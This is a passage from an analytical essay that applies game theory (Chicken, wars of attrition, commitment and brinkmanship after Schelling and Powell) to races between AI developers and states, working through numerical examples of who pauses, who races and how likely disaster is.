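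There are few leading AI firms, and they know each other by name. Suppose there are ten, and each gets the average payoff from its games against the other nine. They can settle into a pattern where four race and six pause. Each racer faces three racers among its nine rivals, or 33%, and does better by racing. Each pausing firm faces four, or 44%, and does better by pausing. The overall share of racers matches the mixed equilibrium, though no firm randomises and the theory doesn't determine which four will race. If one of the four became more dangerous, so that its own risk was 2, it would stop and another firm would take its place. For an industry of similar firms, then, the mixed equilibrium is a decent guide to how many will race but a poor one to how a particular firm will respond to its own risk.

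### Why two identifiable sides move away from it

China always faces the United States, not a draw from a pool of interchangeable states, so it can watch what the United States does and respond to that in particular.

Suppose both sides are in the mixed equilibrium and side 1 starts racing 45% of the time instead of 40%. Side 2 would now get 0.25 less by racing than by pausing, so it races less. This makes racing more attractive to side 1, which races more, and so on until side 1 always races and side 2 always pauses. If side 1 had dropped to 35% instead, the roles would be reversed.

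When firms in a population race too much, they meet other firms doing the same, and the damage pushes the share that race back down. Side 1 never meets another side 1, so its extra racing harms it only if side 2 also races, and side 2 responds by racing less.

In general, only pure strategies can be evolutionarily stable if contestants can tell which role each of them has. The classic source for this result is Selten (1978), *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts*. Geritz (2011) proves it in lecture notes, using the fact that a stable pair of strategies must be a strict equilibrium, in which each side would lose by switching. A mixed equilibrium is not strict because a side can switch without losing anything.

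The roles don't have to affect the payoffs. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* studies animal conflicts in which they don't, and attributes the stable outcomes to nature's assignment of roles, which coordinates the animals. The two sides only need different labels, which states always have.

Here is what happens in the running example when side 1's own risk rises to 2. Both sides start at 0.4. At every review, each side changes its probability of racing by a tenth of what it would currently gain by racing instead of pausing. (The tenth is arbitrary.)

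| Review | Side 1 races | Side 2 races | Side 1's gain from racing | Side 2's gain from racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.40 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.45 | −1.25 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.55 | −1.75 | 1.63 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.71 | −2.56 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.91 | −3.56 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −4.00 | 2.00 |

Side 1 changes its behavior first, because racing is no longer worthwhile against a rival that races 40% of the time. Side 2 has no reason to change until it sees side 1 pausing more often, and then it races more. The process ends in the one-sided equilibrium where side 1, the more dangerous developer, pauses and side 2 races. The mixed equilibrium instead predicts that side 1 will still race 40% of the time and side 2 will drop to 20%.

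The forecast about safety improvements is wrong in the same way. If side 1's own risk falls to 0 instead, side 1 races more, side 2 backs off, and side 1 ends up racing alone. Expected harm then drops to zero, rather than rising as it does in the mixed equilibrium. The warning that safety work at one developer may backfire is therefore unreliable for two states that can see and answer each other's moves.

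Which side ends up racing also depends on how often each raced at the start. If side 1 had been racing 60% of the time and side 2 30% when side 1's risk rose to 2, side 1 would have ended up as the one racing despite its higher risk.

Private information can make the random-looking equilibrium stable, but only when it also removes the odd comparative statics. If each side's net gain varies over a range narrower than 5, small departures from the equilibrium still grow and the odd comparative statics remain. If the range is wider than 5, small departures die out, and a side that becomes more dangerous races less.

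### The dispute with Tsebelis

Instability is less of a problem for Tsebelis's own example, a game between police and drivers. That game has no one-sided equilibrium to drift towards, so behaviour circles the mixed equilibrium instead of leaving it. His critics mostly objected to things other than instability.

In the exchange between Bianco, Ordeshook and Tsebelis, Bianco wanted a repeated game, while Ordeshook wanted more than two players and also alleged technical errors. Tsebelis replied to both. Bianco's objection also applies to an AI race, because two states that choose again every year can punish this year's racing by racing next year, which a one-shot game leaves out. Tsebelis stated his claim about payoff changes most bluntly in *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (1990). Weissing and Ostrom argued that the claim holds in some cases but not in others.

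Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1992), in *Are Equilibrium Strategies Unaffected by Incentives?*, named the claim the Payoff Irrelevance Proposition and argued that it is usually false. Their first objection is that it fails when the policy-maker moves first. Tsebelis had said that it would still hold, because if the police patrolled more than was necessary to deter speeding, drivers would stop speeding and the police would want to cut back.

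But a police force that has committed itself to a patrol rate can't cut back. Suppose it takes patrols 20% of the time to deter speeding, and the police don't patrol because the harm from speeding doesn't justify the expense. If a higher fine means that patrols 10% of the time are enough, and those are worth the expense, the police will patrol and the higher fine will have stopped the speeding. An AI regulator that could announce an inspection rate and stick to it would be in the same position.

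Their second objection is that even when both players move at once, the proposition holds only if the options are discrete and the change in payoffs is small. Developers have more than two options, because they can race a little. Suppose each side chooses a pace between 0 and 1, and that haste lowers its payoff by 4 times the square of its pace, on top of the usual risks. In equilibrium both choose a pace of about 0.15. If side 1's own risk then rises from 1 to 1.2, side 1 slows to 0.11 and side 2 speeds up to 0.18.

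However, letting the sides choose their pace continuously doesn't always mean that a side slows down when its own risk rises. If the penalty for haste is only the square of the pace, both sides start at 0.29, and the same rise in side 1's risk makes side 1 speed up to 0.30 and side 2 slow down to 0.24. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen are right that side 1's behaviour changes in both cases, but here the change is counterintuitive. Like the mixed equilibrium, this one is unstable.

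Tullock (1995), in *Further Comments on Penalty and Crime*, raised a more practical objection. He took Tsebelis to be assuming that the police undermine the legislature's penalties to suit their own goals, and replied that their supervisors wouldn't let them. That is a reasonable point about police forces, but it applies much less to a model of two rival states, because nobody supervises them, and a government that makes its own developers more careful has no authority over how a foreign rival responds.

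### When neither side knows who will yield

The mixed equilibrium is most plausible as a prediction when the two sides choose once, in secret, and cannot revise their choices. The adjustment in the table takes several rounds in which each side watches the other. If the decisive stage of an AI race were short and hidden, the two sides might have no chance to observe each other and adjust.

Suppose also that the sides are alike and that neither has a reason to expect one of them in particular to yield. Any reasoning that is right for side 1 is then right for side 2, and racing with probability 0.4 is the only conclusion both could reach without either wanting to deviate from it.

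For the two sides to arrive at the mixed equilibrium, racing with probability 0.4, each has to think that the other has followed the same argument and expects its rival to have done so too. Not knowing what the rival will do isn't enough, because a side that thought its rival equally likely to race or pause would pause.

This defence is also weakest where the mixed equilibrium's prediction is most surprising. Once both sides know that side 1 has become more dangerous, they are no longer alike, and both have some reason to expect side 1 to be the one that pauses. In the mixed equilibrium, this news should cut side 2's probability of racing from 40% to 20%, but the two sides could instead use it to settle on a one-sided equilibrium in which side 2 always races.

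The defence works better when the differences point in opposite directions. Side 1 might be more dangerous but also ahead, so that side 1 thinks its lead entitles it to race, while side 2 thinks side 1's poor safety record means side 1 should stop. The two sides would then have no shared expectation, and a further small change in side 1's risk wouldn't create one. But even here the mixed equilibrium may be too optimistic. When side 1's risk is 2, the chance of a mutual race in that equilibrium is 8%. If each side is confident that its own argument is decisive, both will race.

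## Racing until one side gives up: the war of attrition

A mutual race is the worst outcome in Chicken, but either side can still stop before disaster strikes. Each would rather the other stopped first. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides suffer losses or risk harm until one gives up. John Maynard Smith introduced the game in 1974 to study animal conflicts. Economists have since applied it to strikes, price wars and firms that stay in a declining industry hoping a competitor will leave.

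Suppose that while both sides race, disaster strikes at a rate λ (lambda) of 2% a year. When one side gives up, it stops for good, the danger ends, and the other side takes the prize. We measure payoffs relative to giving up, so giving up is worth 0, winning is worth v = 10, and disaster is a loss of D = 100.

Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, worked out all the equilibria of such games when each side knows the other's payoffs. In some of them, one side plans to race forever and the other gives up at once, because it can only lose by holding out. The first side loses nothing by its plan, since it never has to carry it out. Either side can be the one that plans to race forever. These equilibria correspond to the one-sided equilibria of Chicken, and they involve no danger.

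### How fast each side gives up

In the other equilibria, each side gives up at a random time. Suppose side 2 gives up at a rate of h2 a year. For as long as side 1 holds out, it expects to gain h2 × v1 a year from the chance that side 2 stops, and to lose λ × D1 a year from the chance of disaster. Side 1 is willing to stop at a random time only if the two are equal, which gives:

h2 = λD1/v1

By the same reasoning, h1 = λD2/v2. With the numbers above, each side gives up at a rate of 0.02 × 100/10 = 0.2 a year.

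The race ends when one side gives up or disaster strikes, which happens at a total rate of 0.42 a year, so it lasts 2.4 years on average. Disaster comes first with probability 0.02/0.42 = 1/21, or about 4.8%. Each side wins with probability 10/21, and its expected gain from winning equals its expected loss from disaster, so the contest is worth nothing on average to either side. Tossing a coin to decide who gives up would be worth an average of 5 to each.

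The chance of disaster does not depend on λ. In general it is 1/(1 + D1/v1 + D2/v2), because λ multiplies all three rates and cancels. If the race were half as dangerous, at 1% a year, each side would give up half as fast. The race would last 4.8 years on average and carry the same total risk of 4.8%. A safety measure that halved the annual danger would buy time but no safety, unless somebody used the time. (Barry Nalebuff found a similar neutrality in brinkmanship.)

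The cancellation is exact only if the risk of disaster is the sole drawback of holding out. Suppose racing also costs each side 1 a year in money. Each then gives up at a rate of 0.3 a year, and the chance of disaster is 3.2%. Halving λ now cuts that chance to 2.4%, because the expense gives each side a reason to stop even when the danger is low.

Hendricks and colleagues also show that one side, but not both, may give up at the first moment with positive probability. If it doesn't, the two rates apply as before. If both might stop at that moment, each would do better to wait an instant and see whether the other had. The probability of giving up at the start can take any value, so there are infinitely many equilibria, and the payoffs don't determine which one the two sides will reach.

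### When one side has more to lose

Now suppose that side 1 would lose 200 in a disaster instead of 100. Side 1 still gives up at a rate of 0.2 a year, because that rate depends on side 2's payoffs, which haven't changed. But side 2 now has to give up at a rate of 0.4 a year, because side 1 needs a better chance of winning to risk the larger loss. If neither side gives up at the very start, side 1 therefore wins two-thirds of the races that end with one side giving up, even though it has more to lose. The chance of disaster falls to 1/31, or 3.2%.

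As in the one-shot mixed equilibrium, one side's loss affects only the other side's behaviour. Myatt (2005), in *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition*, calls such an equilibrium "quirky" because the stronger player gives up faster than the weaker one. It would be strange if a government could outlast its opponent because it was more frightened.

### A small chance of a stubborn rival

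So far each side has been certain that the other would give up eventually. Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson (1989), in *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, drop that assumption by allowing that each player might be following an "irrational" strategy. They show that this can leave a single equilibrium, in which the weaker player gives up immediately. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, reach a similar result for two bargainers, each of whom might be a stubborn type that never accepts less than a fixed share. Their bargainers lose from delay rather than disaster, but the same reasoning applies to a race.

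Suppose each side has a 1% chance of being stubborn, and disaster is still twice as bad for side 1 as for side 2. A side that isn't stubborn must still be indifferent about when to stop, so the stopping rates stay at 0.2 and 0.4 a year. But a stubborn side never stops, so the longer a side holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn.

Side 2 is expected to give up quickly, so each year it holds out is strong evidence that it is stubborn. Leaving aside disaster and anything side 1 does, the chance that side 2 is still holding out after t years is e^(−0.4t), which falls to 1% after 11.5 years. The chance that side 2 was stubborn from the start is also 1%, so by then side 1 would be sure that it is. Side 1 gives up at half the rate, so side 2 would need 23 years to be equally sure that side 1 is stubborn.

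The two sides can't reach certainty at different times. After 11.5 years, side 1 would know that side 2 will never stop, and would give up immediately unless it was stubborn itself. Side 2 would foresee this and refuse to stop during the preceding weeks. Side 1 would then have no reason to bear the danger of those weeks and would stop before them, so the supposed equilibrium isn't one.

Side 1 therefore has to catch up, and it can do so only at the very start. If it gives up immediately with probability 90%, the remaining 10% includes the 1% chance that it is stubborn. If side 1 is still racing a moment later, the probability that it is stubborn has therefore risen from 1% to 10%. If both sides then keep racing, the probability that each is stubborn reaches 100% after 11.5 years.

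| Years of mutual racing | Chance side 2 is stubborn | Chance side 1 is stubborn, if it never gives up at the start | Chance side 1 is stubborn, if it gives up at the start 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the start | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 7% | 3% | 27% |
| 10 | 55% | 7% | 74% |
| 11.5 | 100% | 10% | 100% |

Levin's lecture notes on Abreu and Gul's model, *Bargaining and Reputation* (2006), give the general formula. Suppose each side is stubborn with probability z, and side 1 gives up at a rate h1 that is slower than side 2's rate h2. Then side 1 stops immediately with probability 1 − z^(1 − h1/h2). Here z = 0.01 and h1/h2 = 0.5, so the probability is 1 − 0.01^0.5 = 0.9.

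| | Side 1 wins | Side 2 wins | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal losses, no stubborn types | 47.6% | 47.6% | 4.8% |
| Side 1 loses twice as much, no stubborn types | 64.5% | 32.3% | 3.2% |
| Side 1 loses twice as much, 1% stubborn types | 6.4% | 93.2% | 0.3% |

The doubt reverses the result because the equilibrium without it has no last stage. Two sides that will both give up eventually can hold out indefinitely at any pair of rates that keeps them indifferent. Once stubborn types are possible, the rates have to be consistent with each other at the end of the contest, and that determines what must happen at the beginning. The 90% was already one of the infinitely many starting probabilities that Hendricks and colleagues allow, and the doubt rules out the others.

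The reversal gets stronger as the initial chance of stubbornness falls. If that chance is 10%, side 1 gives up at once with probability 68%, and if it is one in a million, with probability 99.9%. When each side suspects the other less at first, both take longer to become convincing, and side 1 falls further behind. The reversal is weaker when the sides differ less. If side 1 would lose 110 in a disaster instead of 200, it gives up at once with probability only 34%.

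Two equal sides, however, convince each other that they are stubborn at the same speed, so neither has to stop at the start, and a 1% chance of stubbornness leaves the risk of disaster at 4.8%. If each side is stubborn with probability 50%, the risk rises to about 27%, mostly because a quarter of such races are between two sides that will never stop.

### Reputation and what each side demands

Side 1 could overcome its greater fear with a stronger reputation. If side 2 is stubborn with probability 1%, side 1's probability of being stubborn must exceed 10% for it to become convincing first. At 20%, side 2 rather than side 1 should give up at once, with probability 75%. According to Levin, neither bargainer wants to show that it is rational, because that amounts to admitting defeat. A developer that announced it would stop if the danger grew too great would, at least in this model, make the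 mistake of showing that it is rational.

Abreu and Gul also find that the more a bargainer demands, the weaker it is. In a race, a side can demand less by promising the other a share. Suppose the two sides are equal, and side 2 offers side 1 access to its technology if side 1 gives up. The offer is worth 5 to side 1 and lowers side 2's payoff by only 1. For side 1, winning is now only 5 better than giving up, while disaster is 105 worse. With a 1% chance that each side is stubborn, side 1 now gives up at once with probability 89%, compared with zero without the offer. This requires that a stubborn side 2 would make the same offer, since otherwise the offer would reveal that side 2 was open to compromise.

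It isn't obvious who the stubborn types in an AI race would be, but they need not be irrational. *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly*, by Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole (1986), models two firms in a declining industry. As Myatt describes it, neither firm knows the other's cost of staying, which is negative for firms that can stay profitable forever even with a competitor. A developer that thinks the danger is imaginary would be stubborn in the same sense, as would a government that considers second place as bad as extinction. The probability of each seems higher than one in a hundred.

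### Other reasons for the weaker side to yield

When each side knows only its own value for the prize, the contest still has many equilibria. Nalebuff and Riley examined the asymmetric ones in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition* (1985). In the extreme case, one side would fight forever and the other quits immediately, regardless of which side values the prize more.

Myatt changes the game in three ways, each of which leaves a single equilibrium. In the first, each player may be unable to quit. In the second, the winner also loses something for having been prepared to hold out longer. In the third, there is a time limit, after which the prize is awarded at random. In all three, as the change becomes very small, the player whom both sides expected to be weaker almost always quits at once, even if it secretly values the prize more. A side therefore gains by seeming to want the prize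 more than it does. Myatt adds that unless the change is extremely small, the player expected to be weaker quits quickly but not instantly.

A known end date can have the same effect without any private information. Suppose both sides know when AGI will arrive, and each is equally likely to get it if both are still racing then. Against a rival that will race to the end, racing through the last stretch is worth 5 if there is no disaster. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100 for a side, racing through that stretch is worthwhile when it is shorter than 2.4 years. If the loss would be 200, the stretch has to be shorter than 1.2 years.

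With two years left, therefore, side 2 will race to the end whatever side 1 does, and side 1 would rather stop. Shortly before the 2.4-year mark, side 2 expects side 1 to stop soon, so it holds out. Side 1 knows this and stops earlier, and the same reasoning applies at each earlier point, back to the start of the race. The theorems of Hendricks and colleagues confirm this. With a fixed end and unequal sides, the equilibria with random stopping times generally disappear, and here side 1, which has more to lose, gives up at the outset.

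If nobody knows when AGI will arrive, neither side can reason backwards from a fixed date. Suppose it arrives at a rate of 10% a year while both sides race, and each side would lose 100 in a disaster. The chance of winning outright gives each side another reason to hold out, so each gives up at a rate of 15% a year instead of 20%. The chance of disaster stays at 1/21, because AGI's arrival ends the race exactly as often as the lost concessions would have. If the arrival rate is above 40% a year, neither side ever gives up, so a belief that AGI is very close can turn a war of attrition into a simple race to build it first.

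### Two firms that can each stop only once

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published two months before the same authors' model of pacing, applies the war of attrition to AI firms. Each firm advances its technology at a fixed speed until it stops, and it can't start again. Profits and disasters work much as they do in the pacing model, except that the risk of disaster comes only from developing the most advanced technology, not from having it. The risk therefore lasts until both firms have stopped.

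A firm that stops first needs its rival to follow. The paper begins with two January 2026 statements in which Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic favoured a pause if every competitor paused too.

If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race has a ceiling. This is the point where a firm racing alone would stop, because the rate of disaster has caught up with the percentage growth in its profits from further development. At the ceiling, each firm knows that if it stops, its rival will stop too, so neither has a reason to go further. The same argument works for more than two firms, with each stop setting off the next. Competition still always takes the technology at least as far as a monopolist would, and often further.

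Slow detection can remove the ceiling. Suppose a firm learns only after a random delay that its rival has stopped. If the delay is long enough, a firm that stops loses ground for years while the danger continues, so it may prefer to race, and both firms racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium. In one example with a discount rate of 0.1, this happens when the average delay exceeds 15 units of time, or 15 years if the discount rate is annual. At the lowest level of danger the example allows, the threshold is 5 years. It's hard to imagine competitors taking that long to notice that a leading AI developer had halted all frontier work, so slow detection alone probably wouldn't keep two such firms racing.

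With faster detection, both firms eventually stop, but each would prefer to stop second, because the second firm keeps advancing until it learns that the first has stopped. This creates a war of attrition. A shorter detection delay reduces the reward for stopping second, but not the harm from both firms continuing to race. Under fairly mild conditions, the firms overshoot the ceiling by an amount at most roughly proportional to the delay.

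Trust matters as well. Fudenberg and Koh add firms that never stop, which they call crazy types. When detection takes two units of time on average, their formulas give three ranges in the example:

- If each firm thinks its rival has less than about a 9% chance of being rational, every equilibrium is a race until disaster.
- Between about 9% and 17%, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria.
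- Above about 17%, an endless race between two rational firms becomes less and less likely as trust grows.

These thresholds are surprisingly low because racing on is so dangerous in the example that a firm does better to trust its rival even when the rival is probably crazy. If the hazard were milder, the firms would need more trust.

Better monitoring can prevent firms from stopping together. If both firms have agreed to stop on a certain date, each may prefer to wait for proof that the other has done so, and with fast detection it loses little by waiting. At a trust level of about 8%, stopping together is possible when detection takes more than about 2.3 units of time or less than about 0.6, but not in between. Below 0.6, a firm can stop first without losing too much because its rival will soon know.

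The possibility of a stubborn rival has opposite effects in the two models. In the simple war of attrition, the danger ends when one side stops, so a side that expects a stubborn rival should give up. A small doubt about whether a rival is stubborn can therefore make the race safer, and a firm would blunder by admitting that it would stop first. In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger lasts as long as anyone races. Giving up to a stubborn rival doesn't end it, so both firms want to be known as rational. Hassabis and Amodei's statements would be useful in this model.

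### How well the model fits AI developers

Like Chicken, the simple war of attrition doesn't fit a race in which one racer can cause the disaster alone. In the model, giving up is also permanent and ends the danger. Neither assumption generally holds in AI development, and the consequences are sometimes unexpected.

A developer that pauses can start again. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model allows for this, but in the war of attrition a side that gives up loses the whole prize. Suppose instead that it loses only a temporary lead worth 1 and the contest then restarts, for ten rounds in all. Each round carries a risk of only 1/201, because sides give up sooner when less is at stake. The total risk over ten rounds is 4.9%, almost the same as for a single contest worth 10. Reversible pauses could still help in other ways, since a side can use them to reward restraint or to find out how its rival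 responds.

Capabilities also persist after a pause, and a system that is already dangerous may stay dangerous. Suppose there is a 10% chance that systems built during the race cause a disaster after one side has stopped. This lowers the value of winning and the benefit of avoiding disaster now by the same proportion, so each side gives up at the same rate as before. The total risk of disaster rises from 4.8% to about 14%.

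If the danger grows over time, as seems likely when systems become more capable, each side becomes increasingly likely to give up at any given moment. The chance of disaster is still 1/21, but the race tends to last through the early, safer years and end when it is most dangerous. This assumes that both sides always know how dangerous the race is. A developer that learned of the danger only from its first serious accident would have held out too long.

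Having more than two developers raises the risk of disaster. Suppose three are racing, the danger lasts until only one is left, and a disaster would also hit those that had dropped out. The first to leave still faces the 4.8% risk from the contest between the other two, so each has more reason to wait for someone else to leave. When the model is solved backward from the two-developer case, each developer again gives up at a rate of 0.2 a year, but two of them must now stop before the danger ends. The total risk is 7.8% with three developers and about 17% with ten.

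That calculation assumes ten similar firms that all play the random equilibrium. Real developers differ in what they would lose, and reputations could push the more fearful ones out early, as they do when there are only two firms. The last to leave would then tend to be the least worried, which is reassuring only if their confidence is justified.

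## Brinkmanship as a way of deciding who yields

In brinkmanship, a side creates danger on purpose so that its rival will yield first, whereas in the war of attrition both sides take the danger as given and decide only how long to bear it. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out much of the theory of brinkmanship during the Cold War. A side can make its rival back down by giving up its own ability to yield, or by starting a process that might end in disaster even if nobody wants it to.

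### Giving up the option to pause

A threat to fight is hard to believe if fighting would also hurt whoever makes the threat. Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, warns that "just saying so won't do it", because the enemy expects the threatener to reconsider when the time comes to fight. His remedy is the old practice of burning bridges. An army that has burned the bridge behind it can't retreat, so its enemy can no longer advance in the hope that it will, and must decide whether to attack knowing that the army has to fight.

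If side 1 has made itself unable to pause, side 2's best response in the running example is to pause, which gives side 1 a payoff of 7. Schelling compares this to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", under which the blame for an accident falls on whoever could still have prevented it. Side 1 benefits by leaving that last chance to side 2. This works only if side 2 sees the commitment before it chooses. Otherwise side 2 behaves as before, and side 1 has only lost its ability to pause.

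A side can commit itself to racing and still keep the option to pause, if pausing carries a large enough penalty. Against a racing rival it gains 3 by pausing, so any penalty above 3 will make it race. A developer might arrange this by promising investors a large payment if it misses a deadline. Money already spent on a data centre doesn't commit it to racing, because the money is gone whether it races or pauses. A government could also hand the decision to an official who thinks the danger is imaginary and would behave like a stubborn type.

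But if side 1 can do this, side 2 probably can too. Suppose both decide simultaneously whether to commit to racing. If neither commits, they play the mixed equilibrium, which is worth 3.4 to each.

| | Side 2 keeps its options open | Side 2 commits |
|---|---|---|
| **Side 1 keeps its options open** | 3.4, 3.4 | 1, 7 |
| **Side 1 commits** | 7, 1 | −2, −2 |

These payoffs again form a game of Chicken, so the problem of who yields has only moved to an earlier stage. In the new game's mixed equilibrium, each side commits with probability 3.6/(3.6 + 3), or about 0.55, so both commit about 30% of the time. Including the cases where neither commits but both race anyway, the chance of a mutual race is about 33%, compared with 16% when commitment was impossible. Each side's expected payoff falls from 3.4 to about 2.1.

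Adding one more stage, with an even earlier chance to commit, raises the probability of a mutual race to 43% and lowers each side's expected payoff to 1.4. As the number of stages grows, the probability approaches 50% and the expected payoff approaches 1, which is what a side gets by yielding.

Being able to commit can also undermine an agreement. If both sides would pause when neither had committed, each would gain 2 by committing first.

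The commitment stage also has one-sided equilibria, and a side that can commit visibly even a day before its rival gets a payoff of 7. This rewards the side that can bind itself fastest, which is not necessarily the safer developer or the one that cares most about winning. Real leaders may be reluctant to try this. According to the political scientist Dan Reiter, they rarely bind themselves this way and prefer to be able to back out of a dispute.

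### Threats that leave something to chance

A side that hasn't committed itself can still threaten its rival with a risk of disaster rather than certain disaster. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) calls this a threat that leaves something to chance. Schelling was responding to the problem that neither superpower could convincingly threaten to start a nuclear war on purpose, because it would be destroyed as well. But either could enter a crisis or a limited war that might escalate out of control.

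Suppose side 2 is racing and side 1 wants it to stop. Side 1 takes a step that has probability x of causing a mutual race neither side can end. If side 1 yields whenever that race doesn't happen, side 2's expected payoff from continuing to race is 7 − 9x. If side 1 asks only that both pause, which would give side 2 a payoff of 5, the threat works when x is above 2/9, or about 22%. If side 1 wants side 2 to pause while it races itself, x must be above about 67%. Side 1 can therefore create less risk if it demands less.

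Limiting the risk also reduces side 1's loss if the threat fails. At x = 22%, side 1 expects 0.33 if side 2 ignores the threat, compared with 1 if it had yielded at once. If the threat works, both pause and side 1 gets 5. The threat is therefore worth making if side 1 thinks it has at least a 14% chance of working. A threat to race with certainty would need at least a 43% chance of working.

But the danger has to be partly out of side 1's control. If side 1 could always stop the process at the last moment, side 2 would expect it to do so. Rushing AI development may create this kind of danger, because a developer that cuts back its testing can't choose which of its systems will fail.

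### Resolve and the side that yields first

How much danger a side will accept depends on what it could win and lose. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of disaster it would run in order to prevail. In Chicken's notation, where disaster means a mutual race that neither side can stop, this gives:

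resolve = (T − S)/(T − P)

A side's resolve is higher if winning is worth more or yielding is worse, and lower if disaster is worse. In the base example, it is 6/9, or about 0.67, for both sides.

If side 1's own risk rises from 1 to 2, its payoffs become T = 6, S = 1 and P = −3, and its resolve falls to 5/9, or 0.56. Side 2's payoffs become T = 7, S = 0 and P = −3, and its resolve rises to 0.70 because yielding now means accepting the risk from a more dangerous racer.

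A side's critical risk depends only on its own danger, while its resolve depends on both sides' dangers. The two measures still always rank the sides in the same order if both sides assign the same value to the interaction risk. In that case, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one in which the side with lower resolve pauses.

To see why a less resolved side yields at once, suppose the sides take turns raising the risk. The first step has a 10% chance of disaster, the next 20%, then 30%, and so on. At any turn a side can yield instead. Side 1 would never take the 60% step, even if it were sure that side 2 would then yield. Side 2 knows this, so it would take the 50% step, and side 1 would yield. Side 1 therefore has nothing to gain from the 40% step. The same reasoning applies to each earlier step, so side 1 shouldn't take any.

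Powell reaches the same conclusion for nuclear crises. A state that knows it is less resolute can back down now, or run a risk for nothing and back down later, so it never escalates. It only needs to know which state is more resolute, not the exact figures.

The example depends on the danger rising with each step until a step is too dangerous for one side but not for the other. In the war of attrition with a constant danger, no such step comes, so either side could yield. The steps must also be small compared with the difference in resolve. If the two figures were 0.66 and 0.68, no step would fall between them, and the outcome would depend on whose turn came at 60%.

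### When neither side knows who is more resolved

Dangerous crises would be hard to explain if the less resolute side always yielded at once. Powell argues that they happen because each state may think it is probably the more resolute one. Powell's 1988 article had already modelled a crisis as a series of moves by two states unsure of each other's resolve. In the 2003 version, each state decides how high to let the risk go before it quits. As the crisis continues, each learns that the other is more resolute than it had thought, until one backs down or disaster strikes.

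Powell compares brinkmanship to an auction in which the highest bidder wins but both bidders pay the second-highest bid. The bids are levels of risk, and the side that quits first determines how much risk both have run. It makes no sense to bid if you know you will lose, because you pay anyway.

Each side holds out until the extra chance of winning is no longer worth the extra chance of disaster. It therefore usually quits well before the risk reaches its resolve. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks there is an even chance that the other's resolve is 10% or less, and a state whose own resolve is 10% runs a risk of only about 1.5%.

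In a simpler version that can be solved by hand, each side knows its own resolve but knows only that its rival's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10%. If both use the same strategy, a side with a resolve of 5% holds out until the total risk reaches about 2%. The chance that the confrontation ends in disaster is about 1.7% on average, or about 19% if the range is 0 to 100%. In both cases, the chance would be zero if each side knew the other's resolve.

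A state also presses harder if its rival believes it is tough, and less hard if it believes its rival is tough. Powell finds that the danger is therefore greatest when the balance of resolve is unclear. If one state seems increasingly tough, the risk of disaster rises at first, as its rival loses confidence in being the more resolute of the two. The risk then falls as it becomes clear that the rival is less resolute.

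The theory of brinkmanship does not require leaders who enjoy taking risks. Powell criticises Richard Betts and Marc Trachtenberg for reading it that way, and thinks their evidence supports the theory. Trachtenberg concluded that leading officials in the Cuban missile crisis believed war could come without a deliberate decision to start one, accepted some risk of it, and consciously used that risk to influence Soviet choices.

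#### Faster danger and better protection

In the simplest war of attrition, halving the yearly danger left the total risk unchanged. Nalebuff (*Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence*, 1986) found the same for brinkmanship, where both sides quit sooner if the danger builds up faster. As Powell puts it, states care about risks rather than time.

This result holds only if each side can see the danger growing. A developer that takes six months to learn how dangerous its systems are will overshoot its limit, and by more the faster progress is.

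Protection against disaster can make disaster more likely. Powell applied his model to American missile defence against a small nuclear state. Defences would make the other state more likely to back down, but they would also make the United States willing to press harder. Powell concludes that, unless the defences were extremely effective, they would probably raise the risk of a nuclear weapon hitting the United States, even if no one overestimated how well they worked.

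A developer that found a way to limit the damage from an AI disaster could be in a similar position. In the random equilibrium of the war of attrition, with a prize of 10 and a loss of 100 for each side, halving side 1's loss raises the chance of disaster from 4.8% to 6.3%. Side 1's expected loss still falls from 4.8 to 3.1, but side 2's rises from 4.8 to 6.3.

#### Military strength

In most accounts of brinkmanship, the outcome depends on resolve and hardly at all on military strength. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, gives strength a role by letting a challenger choose how much power to use. Using more improves its position but also raises the risk of losing control. The challenger uses less power when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. If each additional bit of power adds more risk, conflict becomes less likely at high levels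 of violence but more likely at low ones. Similarly, if all-out racing to build AI became much more dangerous, developers might avoid it but take small safety shortcuts more often.

Evidence from real crises gives mixed support to a theory based on resolve. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) examined 52 pairs of opponents in nuclear crises. He found that states with nuclear superiority were more likely to win, even after controlling for conventional forces, but found only some support for the idea that political stakes shape the outcome. Superiority may increase resolve if it makes a state expect to suffer less in a war. Stakes and fears are also much harder to measure than warheads, so we would expect weaker evidence for their effect even if the theory were right.

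### Does an AI race work like a nuclear crisis?

Powell argues that brinkmanship can be a useful model when there is an outcome that both sides consider worse than giving in, and both can take steps that raise the risk of it. Chicken assumes the first condition, since S is above P. A government that considers second place as bad as extinction has a resolve of 1, and no risk will make it yield.

AI developers can take steps that raise the risk. But the danger in an AI race may continue after one side gives in, whereas in a nuclear crisis it mostly ends. A side that yields therefore gets less safety in return, which is why side 2's resolve rose in the analysis above.

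People also disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas both superpowers knew what a nuclear explosion would do to a city. A developer that speeds up to frighten its rival will fail if the rival thinks AI is safe, and may then have taken the risk for nothing. It may even persuade the rival that speeding up is reasonable.

### Threatened sabotage

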